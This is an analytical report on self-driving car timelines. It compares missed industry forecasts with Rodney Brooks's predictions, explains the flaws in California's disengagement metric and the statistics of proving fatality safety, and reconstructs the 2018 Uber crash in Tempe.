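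By October 2016 Google's cars had driven 2 million miles on public roads, 90 percent of them on city streets, according to Fortune (2016). Human drivers would have about seven police-reported crashes over that distance, so Google could begin to compare rates of ordinary crashes, but not yet of deaths, which are far rarer.

### The forecasts and their deadlines

The early forecasts were fairly cautious. In October 2010 Thrun said deployment was more than eight years away, according to Robohub, and this turned out to be right. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, predicted that in 2023 people would be able to fall asleep in a car and wake up at their destination. Fourteen months later he thought complete autonomy was about two years away. Between 2016 and 2018, several large companies announced their own dates.

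The table counts a forecast as met when the thing described became available, and measures delays to December 2026.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Where it applied | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | One can "count on one hand" the years until people can experience the technology | September 2017 | Not stated | About 3 years late, counting from Waymo's first driverless service open to the public, near Phoenix in October 2020 |
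| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son won't need to take a driving test in four and a half years | About September 2019 | Wherever his son needed to go | Unmet, 7 years overdue |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Anywhere | Unmet, 9 years overdue |
| Musk, January 2016 | Owners can summon a car from across the country "within two years" | January 2018 | Across the US | Unmet, almost 9 years overdue |
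| Ford, August 2016 | A Level 4 car, built in high volume, in commercial ride service | 2021 | Limited areas | Unmet, 5 years overdue. Ford stopped funding its developer in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | September 2021 | Most of a national business | Unmet, 5 years overdue |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch", charging included | End of 2017 | One long route | Unmet, 9 years overdue |
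| General Motors, November 2017 | Commercial launch of robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Limited areas | Small paid service about 2½ years late. Never reached scale |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production | About 2022 | Limited areas | Unmet, 4 years overdue. About 1,500 in service in May 2025 |
| Waymo, May 2018 | Up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans | None | Limited areas | Unmet. The whole fleet was 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 |
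| Musk, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis" | End of 2020 | Wherever regulators allowed | Unmet, 6 years overdue |
| Musk, July 2020 | "basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | End of 2020 | Anywhere | Unmet, 6 years overdue |
| Musk, May 2023 | Full autonomy will probably arrive "this year" | End of 2023 | Anywhere | Unmet, 3 years overdue |

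When California's governor signed a law at Google that allowed companies to test self-driving cars with a human at the wheel, Brin said that many Google employees would try the cars within a year and that the general public would get them several years later, according to Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012). The first forecast came true almost immediately. The second is vague enough that Mahan's ride could count. The table uses a stricter reading, that anyone in the area could order a car with nobody at the wheel.

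Urmson stated his forecast in a TED talk. "My team are committed to making sure that doesn't happen," he said of his son's driving test, according to MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self-drive cars by 2020*. He gave the same motivation in July 2015 in Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project*. The forecast was an aim as much as a prediction, but people don't usually put a date on an aim they think is hopeless. By 2019 he was among the executives backing away from their earlier dates, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a prominent sceptic, noted at the time.

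Ford made its promise in a press release, which said the car would have no steering wheel or pedals. Zimmer published his in an online essay, where he also predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. General Motors gave its date in a presentation to investors. Its subsidiary Cruise started charging for driverless rides in part of San Francisco in 2022, and GM suspended the service the next year.

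Waymo's vehicle orders were upper limits, not quite forecasts, but they indicate how large a fleet the company thought it might need. Waymo said 20,000 Jaguars could provide about a million trips a day. In February 2026, its 3,000 vehicles provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 57,000 a day, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

Musk made far more forecasts than anyone else. Of 24 dated ones from September 2013 to July 2023, 22 failed. The other two came at least partly true, and both concerned software that a driver had to supervise. They were for the highway version of Autopilot, which Tesla released in October 2015, and a wide release of its "Full Self-Driving" test software in November 2022. His later record is a little better. In June 2025 he correctly predicted that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a buyer's home that month. His forecast of an unsupervised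 taxi service in Austin by the same month was half right, because the service opened on time but with a safety monitor in each car.

His deadlines also got shorter over time. In 2015 he said the technology was two or three years away, and from 2019 on he usually said it would be ready that year or the next. Most of his dates would still have been wrong if he had added five years to each.

### What the forecasters were going on

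One reason for optimism was that the cars were improving quickly. Google's software handed control back to the test driver one-seventh as often in late 2015 as a year earlier, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Car’s Computer Got Smarter In 2015*. Urmson found the decline encouraging.

Such figures could produce a forecast of a few years. If a test car goes 5,000 miles between serious failures and that distance grows sevenfold every year, it would reach 300,000 miles, roughly the human distance between police-reported crashes, in about two years, and 84 million miles, the distance per death, in five. If the distance only doubles each year, these milestones take six years and 14 years instead. The comparison is rough because a failure isn't the same as a crash, but the forecast depends on whether improvement continues at the same pace. There was good reason to expect it to slow down,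 because engineers can fix common problems first, and the rare ones that remain take more driving to find.

A second basis for the forecasts was deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on many examples. From 2012 such networks beat other methods of recognizing what is in an image by a wide margin. It was natural to think that most of the work would be done once software could recognize pedestrians as well as people do. Musk argued in 2022 that solving driving meant bringing neural networks and cameras up to human ability, which he expected to happen within the year.

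But recognizing objects is only the first step in the driving loop. A network that labels 99 percent of photographs correctly may do very well in a competition, but a car has to handle a continuous stream of scenes without making a serious mistake even once in thousands of trips. Musk knew this, and said in May 2017 that if a car crashed one time in a thousand, nobody should be comfortable sleeping in it. He underestimated how long it would take to get from that crash rate to a car in which people could sleep.

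The companies' need for money probably encouraged optimism too. GM and Musk made some of their boldest forecasts to investors, and Tesla was also selling software to drivers on the promise that their cars would later drive themselves. A company that gave a later date than its rivals would have had more trouble raising funds. In 2024 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors over Musk's statements, accepting that they were "puffery", or vague optimism that a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on.

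It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered. Ford, Lyft, GM and Waymo all picked dates between 2019 and 2022, which could mean they were copying one another or looking at the same evidence. The money they spent suggests that many of those involved believed what they said, so incentives probably determined which sincere optimists got to run companies, as well as what they said in public.

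Forecasts with a narrower scope did better. Brin's required a service in only one suburb, and it came true about three years late. GM's came true on a small scale after two and a half years, although the business then failed. None of the forecasts of a car that could drive anywhere has come true. Google's maps help explain the difference, because they allowed a company to run a working service in one city while the rest of the country remained out of reach. In public debate, people often mistook a claim about a taxi in Phoenix for a claim about the family car.

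### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks, formerly of MIT, first rode in a Google car in April 2012. He recalls in *No front seat occupants* (Brooks, 2022) that it was a sunny day on the freeway, with someone in the driver's seat, and that people generally expected cars without steering wheels to arrive soon. He came to disagree, writing in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* that driverless cars would arrive much later than most people in technology expected.

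On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) argues that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after a successful demonstration. Most of his predictions about cars have the form "no earlier than" a certain year. The next table gives the main ones on taxis, with his verdicts from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). The last column applies the definition of "driverless" used for the optimists, which allows remote assistance.

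| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict | If remote assistance is allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct. The San Francisco services of 2023 didn't count, because people were helping | About right. Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs less than three months before 2021 |
| Such services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Correct | Correct. Waymo was in three cities at the start of 2025 |
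| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early | Still open |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, even in a restricted area | 2032 | Looks as if it came true in 2024, but it was not what people had expected | Wrong by about 8 years |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open | Open |

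Brooks concluded in January 2026 that his predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight had held up pretty well, and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. His judgment is mostly fair for cars, where he was much closer to the truth than Musk or Zimmer. When Musk promised a million robotaxis by 2020, the investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat them if they appeared, and Brooks said he would join him.

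But a "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right, because the forecaster can choose a distant date and will be correct even if the event never happens. Brooks also wrote that no US freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. That prediction counts as correct, though there still isn't such a lane. In his January 2023 scorecard, Brooks said that he might mark such predictions as too optimistic if the event still hadn't happened years later.

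The fourth row is the real test of Brooks's forecasts, because faster progress than he expected could have proved him wrong. Brooks admits that Waymo offers a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" what he had expected no earlier than 2032. He notes that it's less flexible than a human driver about where it stops, and often doesn't drop him at his door. But his main reason for not conceding that he was wrong is that people sometimes help Waymo's cars.

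### Does a car that asks for help drive itself?

Brooks argues that the companies promised cars that would need no people, but their cars still rely on remote staff whom the public doesn't see. He describes a Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house while the truck's driver was unloading a pallet. The Waymo then turned partway around, paused, and drove off uphill. Brooks infers that a remote worker had told it where to go. He also points to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that replies were delayed and cars blocked junctions. He calls such cars somewhat less than Level 4, and adds that the staff reduce the savings from not having drivers.

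Waymo replied to this kind of criticism in February 2026. It said its remote staff answer specific requests from the driving software, which can accept or reject their advice, rather than watching the cars continuously. About 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week.

There was one person on duty for every 43 vehicles, so the cars couldn't each have had a hidden driver, but they could still have requested help often. Four million miles a week is about 340 miles of driving per hour for each person on duty. Brooks reports a belief that the cars request help every few miles. If they did so every four miles, each person would get 85 requests an hour, or one every 42 seconds. That would be possible if most requests needed only a quick confirmation. Waymo could settle this by publishing its requests per mile, but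 it declined to give a senator that figure and called it "not material", according to The Verge.

Others have criticized this secrecy but have not agreed that the cars aren't driving themselves. In a March report, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" across the industry but described the automated system as responsible for driving the vehicle. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, was more suspicious. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he noted that saying the car is always "in charge" of driving doesn't rule out that a human performs some of it. The transport newsletter Changing Lanes answered that remote assistance was neither new nor scandalous.

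Brooks seems to be wrong about Level 4, since the SAE standard allows remote assistance. He contrasts Waymo with his own company's warehouse robots, which have no remote operators, but people working nearby can grab and redirect them. His point about cost is stronger. A taxi business with many remote workers, cleaners and people paid to close doors might not be much cheaper than one with drivers, depending largely on how often the cars need help.

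The same definition has to apply to every forecaster. If remote help disqualifies a car, Brooks was right about 2032 and even Brin's modest forecast is still unmet. If it doesn't, Brin was about three years too early and Brooks about eight years too late. Brooks has since relaxed the rule for his 50-city prediction and says he will count services like Waymo's. He still expects to be right, because Waymo planned to be in only ten cities by the end of 2026 and would have to expand fivefold in 2027. That is a good argument, but the prediction isn't decided yet.

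### Forecasts that robotaxis would fail

As the deadlines passed, many people who had doubted the dates began to doubt the whole enterprise. In October 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek ran an article by Max Chafkin under a headline saying that self-driving cars were "going nowhere" after $100 billion of investment. Its main source was Anthony Levandowski, a co-founder of Google's project who had turned to automating trucks on industrial sites. The same month Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. In January 2023 Brooks said that profitable self-driving taxis were decades away, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023).

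The "going nowhere" claim was wrong within about two years, when Waymo was running driverless services in three large metropolitan areas. Farley gave no date, so his claim is hard to disprove. Brooks's claim about profits will take a long time to test. By Brooks's account, Waymo's revenue was running at about $350 million a year by the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't show whether the company makes a profit.

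In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. That order applied to Cruise, while Waymo's cars were still carrying passengers in San Francisco when the column appeared.

A few forecasters got close. At a London event in 2013, Brad Templeton, who had advised Google's project, was asked when robotaxis would reach the city and jokingly named June 22, 2026. In his own account, Brad Ideas' *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), he calls this almost exactly right because three companies were waiting for regulators to let them start. By the standard applied to Musk, a service waiting for permission has not arrived, but an error of months over 13 years would still be far smaller than any in the first table.

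## Disengagement counts and the miles needed to prove safety

While companies were missing their deadlines, the public's only regular measure of how well the cars drove came from California. From 2014, the state required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements, the times when the software or the safety driver switched off automated driving. Every winter, journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

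Deaths per mile would be a better measure of safety, but a test fleet can't drive far enough to use it.

### What companies had to report

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and deployment, which means offering the technology to the public. Early in 2025, 31 companies had permits to test with a safety driver, six to test without one, and three to deploy, according to the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*.

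Under the California Code of Regulations, a company with a testing permit had to file a report each year covering the 12 months to the end of November. The report had to list each car's monthly miles, explain each disengagement in plain language, and identify whether the software, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it.

A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. As the companies read the rule, a driver who switched the system off to go to lunch didn't have to report it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the state's definition as limited to certain safety-relevant events. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the state has since dropped the rule, describes it as covering all deactivations, including routine ones. If the regulator and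 the company with the most test miles understood the rule differently, smaller companies probably did too.

The reports excluded simulation, private roads, other states and any system below Level 3, so a Tesla owner's supervised commute didn't count. They also excluded driving under a deployment permit, as California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) notes. Waymo reported 3.35 million test miles for the whole 2025 period, less than its fleet was driving in a single week by February 2026.

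### Ten years of figures

The table gives miles per disengagement for Google's project, later Waymo, and for GM's Cruise, calculated from the companies' filings with the state.

| 12 months to November | Google/Waymo | Cruise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 (from September 2014) | About 1,240 | — |
| 2016 | 5,128 | About 55 |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,254 |
| 2018 | 11,154 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
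| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |
| 2021 | About 7,900 | 41,719 |
| 2022 | About 17,000 | 95,901 |
| 2023 | 17,311 | No disengagements reported |
| 2024 | Below 19,234 | — |
| 2025 | 19,234 | — |

Sources sometimes disagree on miles per disengagement, even though the calculation is simple division. Waymo (2019) reported 11,017 for 2018, while *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a paper on staffing remote operations centers, calculated 11,154 from the filings.

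Waymo's miles per disengagement rose about 24-fold in five years and then fell by almost three-quarters in 2021. The company reported 21 disengagements in 2020 and 292 in 2021, according to The Verge. Waymo blamed a new vehicle, and it was also putting more cars on the streets of San Francisco. Because the 2020 figure is based on only 21 events, the true average that year could have been anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles, but the drop in 2021 is far too big to be chance.

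In 2025, Waymo's figure was still 36 percent below its peak, even though the company had since gone from testing in San Francisco with safety drivers to carrying paying passengers there without them. Judged by this figure alone, Waymo would have seemed to get worse.

### Why the number misleads

The companies decided for themselves which takeovers to report. If a safety driver braked because a car ahead seemed about to pull out, and a simulation later showed that the software would have braked in time, some companies would report the takeover and others wouldn't, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). In 2023 Apple reported 3,194 disengagements, or one every 142 miles, while Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, reported four, or one every 177,602 miles. Apple's software may well have been much worse, but the more than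 thousandfold gap probably also reflects differences in what the companies chose to report.

Cruise had more crashes than disengagements in two months of 2017, according to Consumer Watchdog. A crash can happen without a disengagement, such as when another driver rear-ends a test car waiting at a light, so the counts look suspicious but don't prove that Cruise hid anything.

The disengagement rate also depends on where the cars drive. In 2016 Google's cars drove mostly on suburban streets around Mountain View, while Cruise drove more than 125,000 of its 131,676 miles in 2017 in San Francisco. Because of such differences, a better system can have more disengagements over the same distance. For example, two companies could each test for 200,000 miles, with company B's software going twice as far between disengagements as company A's on both suburban and downtown streets. B could still have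 more disengagements in total if it did most of its testing downtown.

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles per disengagement in suburbs | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Miles per disengagement downtown | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Suburban miles driven | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| Downtown miles driven | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Disengagements | 8 + 20 = 28 | 1 + 40 = 41 |
| Overall miles per disengagement | 7,143 | 4,878 |

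B's software is twice as good as A's, but its overall miles per disengagement are a third lower. A could raise its figure further by driving its cars around the same quiet suburb all year, though it would learn very little. The real figures for 2018, 11,154 miles for Waymo and 5,205 for Cruise, have the same problem. The reports didn't break down miles by type of street, so nobody outside the companies could correct for it.

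Disengagement counts also depend on how safety drivers behave. A company that tells them to take over at the first sign of trouble tests more safely than one that tells them to wait, but it will report more disengagements.

Rates based on very few disengagements are also unreliable. AutoX, a Chinese company, ranked first in 2021 with one disengagement in about 50,100 miles. An analyst quoted by Inside Autonomous Vehicles pointed out that a second disengagement would have halved its score. One disengagement in that distance is statistically compatible with a true average of anywhere from 9,000 to 2 million miles per disengagement.

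Finally, miles per disengagement can't measure the safety of driverless cars, because nobody is at the wheel to take over. A bad decision instead ends in a stop, a call for remote assistance or a crash. Waymo's 2023 figure of 17,311 miles per disengagement covers only the 3.67 million miles it drove with safety drivers. Including its 1.19 million driverless test miles would raise the figure to about 22,900, although the software is the same. Cruise reported more than 2 million driverless miles and no disengagements in 2023, the same year California suspended its permits.

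Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret, since most disengagements don't avert a crash. Human drivers are in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles on average. Waymo's test cars had one disengagement every 19,234 miles in 2025, so without safety drivers they would have matched the human rate only if fewer than one disengagement in 16 had prevented such a crash. The reports didn't give this fraction. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* shows how a company can estimate it. Over 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Waymo counted 18 contacts with other road users or objects, then simulated what would have happened if its safety drivers had not taken over. The simulations added 29 contacts. The safety drivers had therefore probably prevented more contacts than occurred, which neither a crash count nor a disengagement count would show.

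### What the number was good for

The companies with the best figures were among the critics. Waymo and Cruise both rejected the metric in 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020). Yet Waymo (2017) had presented its falling rate as a sign of progress, and Cruise advertised its own figure in 2021. Brad Templeton, the former Google adviser, called disengagements a "messy statistic" in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*

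But without disengagement reports, there would have been no regular public figures. Claims Journal (2018) noted that other states attracted test fleets by not asking for such reports. The companies that disliked the metric did not agree on a replacement, as Hawkins also described in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*.

The reports were most useful for tracking one company's progress on similar roads. Google's miles per disengagement quadrupled between the first two reports while most of its driving stayed in the same suburbs, so unless Google had changed what it reported, its software had almost certainly improved.

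Very large differences in disengagement rates could also distinguish serious programs from weak ones, though the metric couldn't rank the serious ones. In 2017, according to The Robot Report, Mercedes reported a disengagement almost every mile, Nissan one every 208 miles, and Waymo one every 5,596 miles. Templeton thought that in the next year's figures only Waymo's and Cruise's suggested real capability, with Zoox approaching them. Waymo and Cruise bore out his judgment by opening the first driverless services in San Francisco.

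The descriptions of individual disengagements had some value for research. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used them to look for the limits of current systems. But many were repetitive and lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what had happened, according to research reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

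### What replaced it

California has now abandoned disengagement reports. The DMV proposed new rules in April 2025, revised them twice and adopted them on April 28, 2026. It agreed with the industry that drivers often disengage for reasons that have little to do with safety. The companies must now report several other things, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines:

- **System failures.** When a safety driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, the company must report it. This applies whatever a simulation predicts would have happened, which removes one of the old excuses for leaving an event out.
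- **Immobilizations.** A company must report when a driverless car gets stuck, how long it was stopped, and whether it blocked emergency vehicles or stood on railroad tracks.
- **Hard braking.** During testing, a company must report when a car loses at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) while braking at more than 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. The rule applies on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. The report must say what the car braked for, and one permitted answer is "no recognized object".
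- **Miles and crashes.** These reports cover commercial services as well as testing.

Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to a company whose car breaks a traffic law. The monthly reports began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports on commercial services were due by September 30, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The new rules are an improvement, mainly because they cover cars with nobody inside, but none of their measures gives the risk of death. The braking thresholds leave little room for interpretation, though a low count isn't always good, because a car should brake hard when a child runs into the road. Identifying system failures still requires judgment. A broken lidar is clearly a malfunction, but it is less clear whether software that works as designed and misjudges a merging truck has malfunctioned. The reporting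 form lists other road users' actions as a possible cause, which suggests that it has, but companies may disagree again.

### The arithmetic of deaths

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers.

Their simplest case is a fleet that has never had a fatal crash. Suppose deaths occur at random at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then approximately

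P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

To be 95 percent confident that the fleet's death rate is below the human rate, n must be large enough that a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. If C is the confidence level, this means setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C, which gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That is about three times the average distance between deaths for human drivers, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

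Strictly, the formula should use fatal crashes rather than deaths, because deaths in the same crash aren't independent. This barely changes the answer. At the 2024 rate of one fatal crash per 91 million miles, the formula gives 272 million miles.

The requirement of 275 million miles applies only if no one dies during the test. A single death, even one caused entirely by another driver, would raise it to about 435 million.

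Driving 275 million miles would show only that the fleet was no worse than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement would take far more miles. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of three deaths, and a fleet that was 20 percent safer would cause an average of 2.4. The fleet could easily have one death or four by luck, so the result would provide almost no evidence about which rate was the true one.

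If A is the improvement as a fraction, the distance needed is roughly

n = [(1 − A) / A²] × (1.645 + 0.842)² / r

The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent, and 0.842 gives a fleet that really is that much safer an 80 percent chance of passing the test. Demonstrating a 20 percent improvement takes about 11 billion miles. Human drivers would cause around 124 deaths over that distance, and the safer fleet around 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, so a gap of 25 is large enough to stand out. Because A is squared in the denominator, smaller improvements take far more miles to detect. Demonstrating a 50 percent reduction in the death rate would take 1.1 billion miles, while a 10 percent reduction would take 51 billion.

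These distances assume that the cars stay the same throughout, but developers change the software constantly. A new version might handle construction zones better and cyclists worse, and nobody can tell from the miles driven by the old version. If a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week gets new software every eight weeks, each version covers 32 million miles, over which human drivers would cause about a third of a death on average. Some of the evidence from earlier miles still applies, since most of the software carries over and developers can rerun old tests on it. How much to keep depends on engineers' understanding of what they changed and can't be calculated statistically. Engineers have to make the same judgment when a fleet moves onto freeways or into snow.

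The calculation in *Driving to Safety* rules out proving a low death rate with a test fleet before launch, but people can still learn a lot from other evidence, or from the service itself once it is large. The paper is sometimes taken to mean that nobody can know whether self-driving cars are safe. Consumer Watchdog, for instance, quotes its conclusion to argue against a robotaxi launch by Nuro, whose test cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025.

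### Counting injuries instead

Counting a more frequent type of event is one way to reduce the miles needed. The table applies the two formulas to the national figures for 2024 and shows how long a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would take to drive the required miles.

| Outcome | Miles with none, to show the fleet is no worse | Time | Miles to show it is 20 percent better | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
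| Fatal crash | 272 million | 16 months | 11 billion | 54 years |
| Crash with a non-fatal injury | 5.9 million | 10 days | 243 million | 14 months |
| Police-reported crash | 1.6 million | 3 days | 66 million | 4 months |

The "none" columns are unrealistic for the last two rows, because any large fleet will have some crashes, even if only because other drivers hit its cars. But a large service can easily drive enough miles to meet the 20 percent test for injuries, and Waymo's published crash rates rely mainly on outcomes of this kind.

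Injury rates may not be a good guide to death rates. Drunk driving, speeding and unworn seat belts play a large part in deaths in crashes involving human drivers, and a smaller part in minor collisions. A self-driving car could avoid nearly all of these crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people, such as failing to recognize someone lying in the road. A low injury rate makes a low death rate more likely, but someone still has to check the death rate as the cars drive more miles.

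### Safety cases and staged launches

A company can also build an argument from several kinds of evidence and expose the public to risk gradually. California now requires such an argument, called a safety case, before it allows driverless testing. The company must explain why its engineering keeps the risk reasonable and describe its evidence on matters such as equipment failures, AI errors, cybersecurity and remote operations.

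California also requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the minimum for each testing phase at 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

By the RAND formula, 50,000 miles without a crash would show with 95 percent confidence only that the crash rate was below 60 per million miles, about 18 times the rate of police-reported crashes for human-driven vehicles. In the first phase, the safety driver would also have prevented some crashes. The mileage requirement can therefore identify a terrible system, but identifying a mediocre one depends on the safety case.

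A staged launch limits the damage if the safety case turns out to be wrong, because ten cars with a serious fault will harm fewer people than a thousand before somebody notices. But a safety case can address only the dangers its writers thought of, and the writers want the permit. Although California lets the DMV bring in outside experts to review a safety case, it asks companies to describe their evidence rather than hand all of it over, partly because the full evidence would be so long and technical.

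### Simulating rare events

A simulator can run many copies of the driving software at once without endangering anybody. But if simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic, the software still needs hundreds of millions of simulated miles before a fatal crash is likely, and almost all the computation simulates routine driving.

The remedy is to make dangerous events more common in the simulator, then adjust the crash rate to correct for the change. Suppose that in real traffic one encounter in 10,000 involves another driver cutting in sharply, and that the software being tested crashes in one of every 100 such cut-ins. The true crash rate is then one per million encounters, so an ordinary simulation would need about a million encounters to produce a single crash. If the simulator makes half of all encounters sharp cut-ins, a crash happens about once every 200 encounters. Since cut-ins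 are now 5,000 times too common, each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. Multiplying 1/200 by 1/5,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million with a tiny fraction of the computation.

In general, the estimate after N simulated encounters is

crash rate = (1/N) × Σ p(x) / q(x)

where the sum runs over the encounters x that ended in a crash, p(x) is the probability of that encounter in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the simulator. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

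Choosing which events to make more common is hard, because a crash may require two or three drivers to do particular things at particular moments, and the number of combinations is enormous. Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), trained the simulated drivers to find these combinations. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Ordinary driving gives it almost nothing to learn from, because so few moments affect whether a crash happens. The Michigan team therefore cut the uneventful moments out of the training data and joined the critical ones together. The simulated drivers then learned when to try a dangerous maneuver, and drove normally the rest of the time.

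The team tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track while a computer added simulated vehicles to what the car perceived. The method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. A 10,000-fold speedup would reduce 275 million test miles to 27,500.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source traffic simulator from the same university that builds on this idea. The simulator generates dangerous events and estimates a driving system's crash rate from how the system handles them. The estimate for the planner in Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, was about 2,000 times the human crash rate. If the human rate is 3.3 police-reported crashes per million vehicle miles, that would be about one crash every 150 miles.

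That result doesn't apply to Waymo or any other commercial service, whose software is different and private. Autoware's planner is also an easy test for the method, because software that crashes every 150 miles will crash often in an ordinary simulation too. Even if TeraSim's estimate of its crash rate were ten times too high, the planner would still be 200 times worse than people. For a system close to the human level, an error of a factor of two could reverse the conclusion about whether it is safer than people. The simulator therefore has to be far more accurate for these systems, which are the ones regulators would most like to test with it.

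Such an estimate depends on knowing how often dangerous behavior happens in real traffic. If sharp cut-ins occur once in 5,000 encounters, but the calculation above assumes once in 10,000, it gives half the true crash rate, and running more simulations only makes the wrong answer more precise. The simulator also has to be able to produce every important kind of danger. If no simulated truck ever drops a mattress, the estimate leaves out that risk, however good the sampling is.

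The simulated people must react realistically as well. Real drivers brake and swerve to avoid a robot car that has made a mistake. The simulator will overestimate crashes if its drivers are worse at this than real ones, and underestimate them if they are better. The same problem affects Waymo's simulations of what would have happened without a takeover.

How a simulator handles sensors is another source of error. Many simulators give the driving software the exact position of every object, which tests its planning but not its ability to detect a pedestrian in glare or spray. Simulating the raw camera and lidar data tests more of the system, but only as well as the simulated data matches real data. The human benchmark also has to count the same kinds of crashes on the same kinds of roads, or the comparison will be invalid even if the simulation is perfect.

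Developers can partly check a simulator's accuracy by modeling human drivers in it and seeing whether they crash about as often as real people do, and in the same ways. A harder test is to predict a driverless fleet's crash rate before launch and compare it with the actual rate. A large fleet could test the prediction for injuries within months, but the simulator's accuracy on deaths would remain uncertain until the fleet had driven hundreds of millions of miles.

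## Crashes, closures and the first driverless service, 2018–2024

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's sensors and software, was driving itself around a mapped test route with a safety driver at the wheel.

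The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified Herzberg and what path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
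| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
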